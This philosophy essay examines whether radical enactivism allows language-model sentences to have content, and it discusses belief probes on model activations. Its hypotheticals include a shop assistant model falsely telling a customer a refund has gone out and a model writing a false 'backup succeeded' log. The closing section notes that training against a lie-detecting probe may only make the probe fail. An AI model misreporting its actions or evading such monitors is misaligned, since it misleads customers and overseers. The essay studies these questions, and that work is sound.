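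### What enactivists have written about AI

Hutto and Myin developed their theory to explain animals and people, and neither of their two books is about AI, so we have to infer what it implies about language models. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff says that AI systems are not his target but could have been, because deep neural networks also rest on many mathematical idealisations. His warning against reading a model's idealised features into the system it describes therefore applies to artificial systems as well as biological ones, but it does not settle whether a network's sentences mean anything.

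Other enactivists have asked whether AI systems have minds or agency at all. Many of them hold that all cognition is sense-making, in which a living being evaluates its situation from its own perspective, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser maintained in 2024 that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant. The paper replies that this view owes much of its plausibility to past failures of AI, and that language models have since overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge in practice. Enactivists then have to accept either that a model can make sense of things without a living body or that skilled language use doesn't require sense-making.

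In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) look for a position between inflated and deflated accounts of language models, and focus especially on whether the models are agents. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs focus more on meaning. They argue that much of it lies in patterns of use, and that a model can capture the statistical outlines of these patterns.

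In an interview with Mölder (2022), *A Synthetic, Frankenstein Philosopher Using Analytic Tools to Test Possibilities*, Hutto doubted that sense-making is the mark of all cognition, so he could easily accept that language use doesn't require it. He therefore can't exclude language models simply because they lack sense-making. If he excludes them, he has to do so on the basis of what he and Myin say about content.

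### Inside the model

Radical enactivists can describe the inside of a model much as Hutto and Myin describe the brain. Training has tuned the weights so that some activations covary with cities or months and help to produce suitable text. On this view, the model exploits regularities without content, so none of these activations is true or false. The map of places in Llama-2 would be like the neural activity that lets a dog recognise its owner.

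The model might still be directed at something, even without content. If a history of shaping is enough for Ur-intentionality, a text-only model would be directed at words and not at the things words refer to, such as towns, because next-token training shaped it to respond to text.

Models that control robots are a different case. Google's Gemini Robotics, for example, is trained on images, language, action trajectories and the states of the robot's own body. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training such systems preserves some inner states because these help the system choose actions that have the right effect in the world, and they connect this kind of selection with content. A radical enactivist could accept their description and conclude only that the robot is directed at the cup it picks up. It is uncertain whether Hutto and Myin would attribute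 this directedness, which they call Ur-intentionality, to a machine, since they explain it by biological function. But they also allow that learning can fix what a creature is directed at, and it is hard to see why that learning would have to take place in living tissue.

### Sentences with derived content

Radical enactivists can say that an AI model's sentences have derived content, since they already hold that content comes from public practices. The words on a station's departure board have content of this kind. If the board lists a late train as on time, what it shows is false, although nobody thinks the board has a mind. The words have correctness conditions because of how people use English, and the railway uses them to make claims. On this view, a model that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has produced a false sentence, even if nothing inside the model is false.

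In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton reports that Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argued in 2025 that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. Leighton replies that maps, diagrams and written inscriptions also lack intentions, yet people still draw conclusions from them and correct them. Earlier attempts to show that models use words meaningfully applied theories of mental content. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, instead recommends theories of linguistic content, such as Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. This suits radical enactivists, who can then say that the content comes from the community's language, without finding any in the model.

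Radical enactivists should not say that a sentence gets its content when somebody reads it. Suppose a model writes "The backup succeeded" in a log file that nobody opens, and the backup failed. If the sentence needed a reader to have content, it would be neither true nor false until someone opened the file. It is more natural to say that the sentence was false all along, as it would be in an unread diary, because the conventions of English already gave it a meaning.

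It is harder to say who is making the claim. The departure board's claims are the railway's, but a model may produce a sentence that nobody wrote or approved. Leighton assigns responsibility to the developers, the companies that deploy the model and its users. That works well when a shop's chatbot promises a refund, because the shop can honour the promise or withdraw it. It is less clear who is claiming the sentence in the log. Perhaps nobody is, and the sentence can be false without anyone being wrong.

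### Whether a model makes claims of its own

Hutto and Myin trace content to the mastery of socio-cultural practices, and nothing in their account restricts content to humans. Developers train language models on a large record of people making claims, objecting and giving reasons, and human reviewers then reward the models for conceding mistakes. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user says he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the Texan town, including its replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. If a child did this, we would say she had understood the correction.

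On Hutto and Myin's account, people developed public symbols by building on social abilities they already had. A language model, however, starts with the symbols. This excludes it from these practices only if the human order is required, rather than just how it happened for us. The first sailors may have learned to navigate by following coastlines, but someone who learns from charts can navigate too. Hutto and Myin offer their sequence as an account of natural origins, which leaves room for other routes. But they also say that symbols scaffold abilities that people inherit, and a model may have no comparable abilities.

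Their requirement for claims is a more serious obstacle. Participants have to represent things as being a certain way "independently of what might be said about them", but next-token training, as the Kraków example showed, rewards a model for predicting what people write even when it is false. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether models understand language and explains a related worry of Stevan Harnad's. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up symbols and find more symbols, never reaching anything outside language.

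Reviewers, test programs and search tools add other standards for a model's output. A model that withdraws a widely repeated falsehood after checking a public record comes closer to meeting Hutto and Myin's requirements for content. It is hard to judge how close, because they have not yet explained how a whole human group can be wrong together.

Leighton, who draws on the same work by Price as Hutto and Myin do, doubts that models bind themselves to standards as people do when they make claims. Leighton distinguishes being sensitive to norms, which means adjusting when one's output breaks them, from being responsible to norms, which means recognising that one's claims are commitments. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital will apologise and switch to Canberra when a user corrects it. In a new conversation it may give Sydney as the answer again, which Leighton takes to show that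 it never really revised anything. Leighton adds that written reasoning and long-term memory don't change this, because a model can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as its own commitment.

A model's forgetting between conversations proves less than Leighton suggests. A man with severe amnesia may forget a correction within minutes, but until then he can defend a claim or concede a point. A model could also keep a record of its claims, search it for contradictions and tell earlier users which answers it had withdrawn. That would supply much of the consistency that Leighton finds missing. Leighton could reply that the model still wouldn't be aware of itself as making commitments, but that requirement may be too strict. Two-year-olds presumably don't think of themselves as having obligations either, and Leighton uses their language as a counterexample to another demanding theory.

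For Hutto and Myin, then, the answer depends on what binding oneself to a claim consists in. If it consists in how a speaker responds to challenges over time, some models may already do a fair amount of it. If the claim has to matter to the speaker, perhaps because she wants others to trust her, models probably don't qualify. But this requirement resembles the perspective of care and concern that other enactivists build into sense-making, and Hutto is sceptical of making such a perspective a condition on all cognition. He could still make it a condition on claiming, but he would need to explain why claiming requires it when much other cognition doesn't.

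### The rat and the language model

Radical enactivists deny that a rat has a false belief when it runs to the empty arm of a maze, even though it has explored the maze and will go hungry if it fails. Yet they have to take seriously the possibility that a language model, which has never sought food, has thoughts about food because it writes "The food is in the left arm". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes language models as the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything like the perception, development or evolution thought to give animals their representations. Before language models, anyone who composed new true and false sentences was also a living creature with a basic mind, so nobody had to say whether the ability to compose sentences or the basic mind was responsible for content.

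Radical enactivists can consistently say that a language model's sentences have content and that a rat running a maze has none. A guidebook can also describe a maze, which a rat can't do, without being better than the rat at getting through one. If radical enactivists say that the model's sentences have only derived content, the case is no stranger than any other piece of writing. It becomes strange if they say that the model makes claims of its own. They could avoid saying this by requiring the kind of bodily interaction with the world that the rat has, but then they would have to explain how that interaction helps give claims truth conditions. Millikan could reply that she has already explained this, and that the rat therefore has content too.

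### What a belief probe detects

Researchers sometimes look for a model's beliefs by fitting a probe to its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 paper "The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying". Researchers can fit such a probe much as Gurnee and Tegmark did, but to statements labelled true or false instead of place names.

Suppose a probe of this kind correctly classifies 95 of 100 new statements as true or false. An online shop uses the same model as an assistant. When a customer asks about a refund, the assistant writes "Your refund has gone out", although the records it has just read show that it hasn't. The probe classifies the sentence as false. One might conclude that the model believed the refund was still unpaid and lied.

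We need to know what the probe responds to before drawing any philosophical conclusion from it. Most of the true statements used to build it were probably also common in writing, so it may detect familiar statements, or statements that a reviewer would approve, rather than true ones. In the refund case, it may detect only that a sentence conflicts with earlier text in the prompt. Researchers could test the probe on falsehoods that nearly everyone repeats. They would also have to check whether the model uses what the probe detects. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to find their way around the city.

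Someone who accepts that content can come from exploited resemblance would want to alter the activations and see what else changed. Suppose that when researchers reverse the state the probe reads, the assistant changes its answer and also removes the customer from its list of people owed money. This would suggest that the state belongs to a larger structure that links an unpaid refund to a debt and a debt to a payment to make, as they are linked in the shop. If training preserved the use of this structure because it matches such facts, then on this view the structure represents the refund as unpaid. The probe's reading alone wouldn't show this, because a single signal that can only be "true" or "false" has hardly any structure that could match anything. The larger structure wouldn't settle whether the model has a belief, a question that Yetman leaves open.

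A radical enactivist could accept all these experimental results and compare the probe to a polygraph. A polygraph measures sweating and pulse, which may covary with lying, but nobody thinks that sweat describes anything. On this view, the probe has found a state that covaries with the truth of certain English sentences and affects what the model does, but calling that state a belief is a further step. According to *The primacy of skilled intentionality* (2015), Hutto and Glenda Satne trace our concepts of belief and desire to the language games in which we make sense of people's reasons for acting. In *Demystifying Davidson* (2017), Hutto and Satne also draw on Donald Davidson's holism, the view that a thought has its content only together with many others. If they are right, we should look for beliefs in what the whole system claims, defends and withdraws, and a probe could at most provide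 supporting evidence.

Egan treats content as a gloss, so for her the theory consists of the activations, the weighted sum and their effects on the output. "The model believes that the refund is unpaid" is a label that helps researchers connect this theory with the behaviour they want to explain. Similarly, she says that a calculator adds 53 and 47 if its causal organisation takes it from states we can map to those numbers to a state we can map to 100, and she asks what more adding could be. Kirchhoff replied that we may be able to interpret a system in a way that isn't true of it. The probe gives some support to his reply, because "true", "widely repeated" and "likely to please a reviewer" might all fit the same state. Egan could answer that further tests will rule out some of these labels, and that researchers may choose among the rest according to what they want to explain.

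The table shows what each view allows us to say about the assistant, assuming that the experiments come out as described.

| Claim | Exploited resemblance | Radical enactivism | Content as a gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence to the customer was false | Yes | Yes, by the standards of English | Yes |
| The state that the probe reads affects what the assistant does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant told the customer one thing and acted on another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
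| An inner state represented the refund as unpaid | Yes | No | As a useful label |
| The assistant lied | Only if it also had a belief and meant to mislead | Only if it makes claims of its own | As a useful label |

The first three claims are enough for a lot of work on honesty. The shop can count how often the assistant's sentences are false and check whether they are false more often when the truth would annoy a customer. It can also compare what the assistant writes with what it does. If the assistant tells the customer that the refund has gone out but keeps the refund on its list of payments to make, something is wrong, whether or not it has beliefs. An engineer can also use the probe as a warning sign without settling whether the assistant has beliefs, provided that she has measured how often the probe fails on cases like the shop's.

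People who hold these views would disagree more about blame. If the assistant lied, it may make sense to blame it for the false sentence, as we would blame a dishonest clerk. On the derived-content view, the sentence is more like an error on a departure board, and the complaint should go to the shop or the developer.

All three views also support caution about training a model until the probe stops raising alarms, because such training rewards any change that stops the alarms. The assistant might start telling customers the truth, or its activations might shift so that the probe no longer separates true sentences from false ones. The shop would have to compare the assistant's sentences with its own payment records to find out which had happened.
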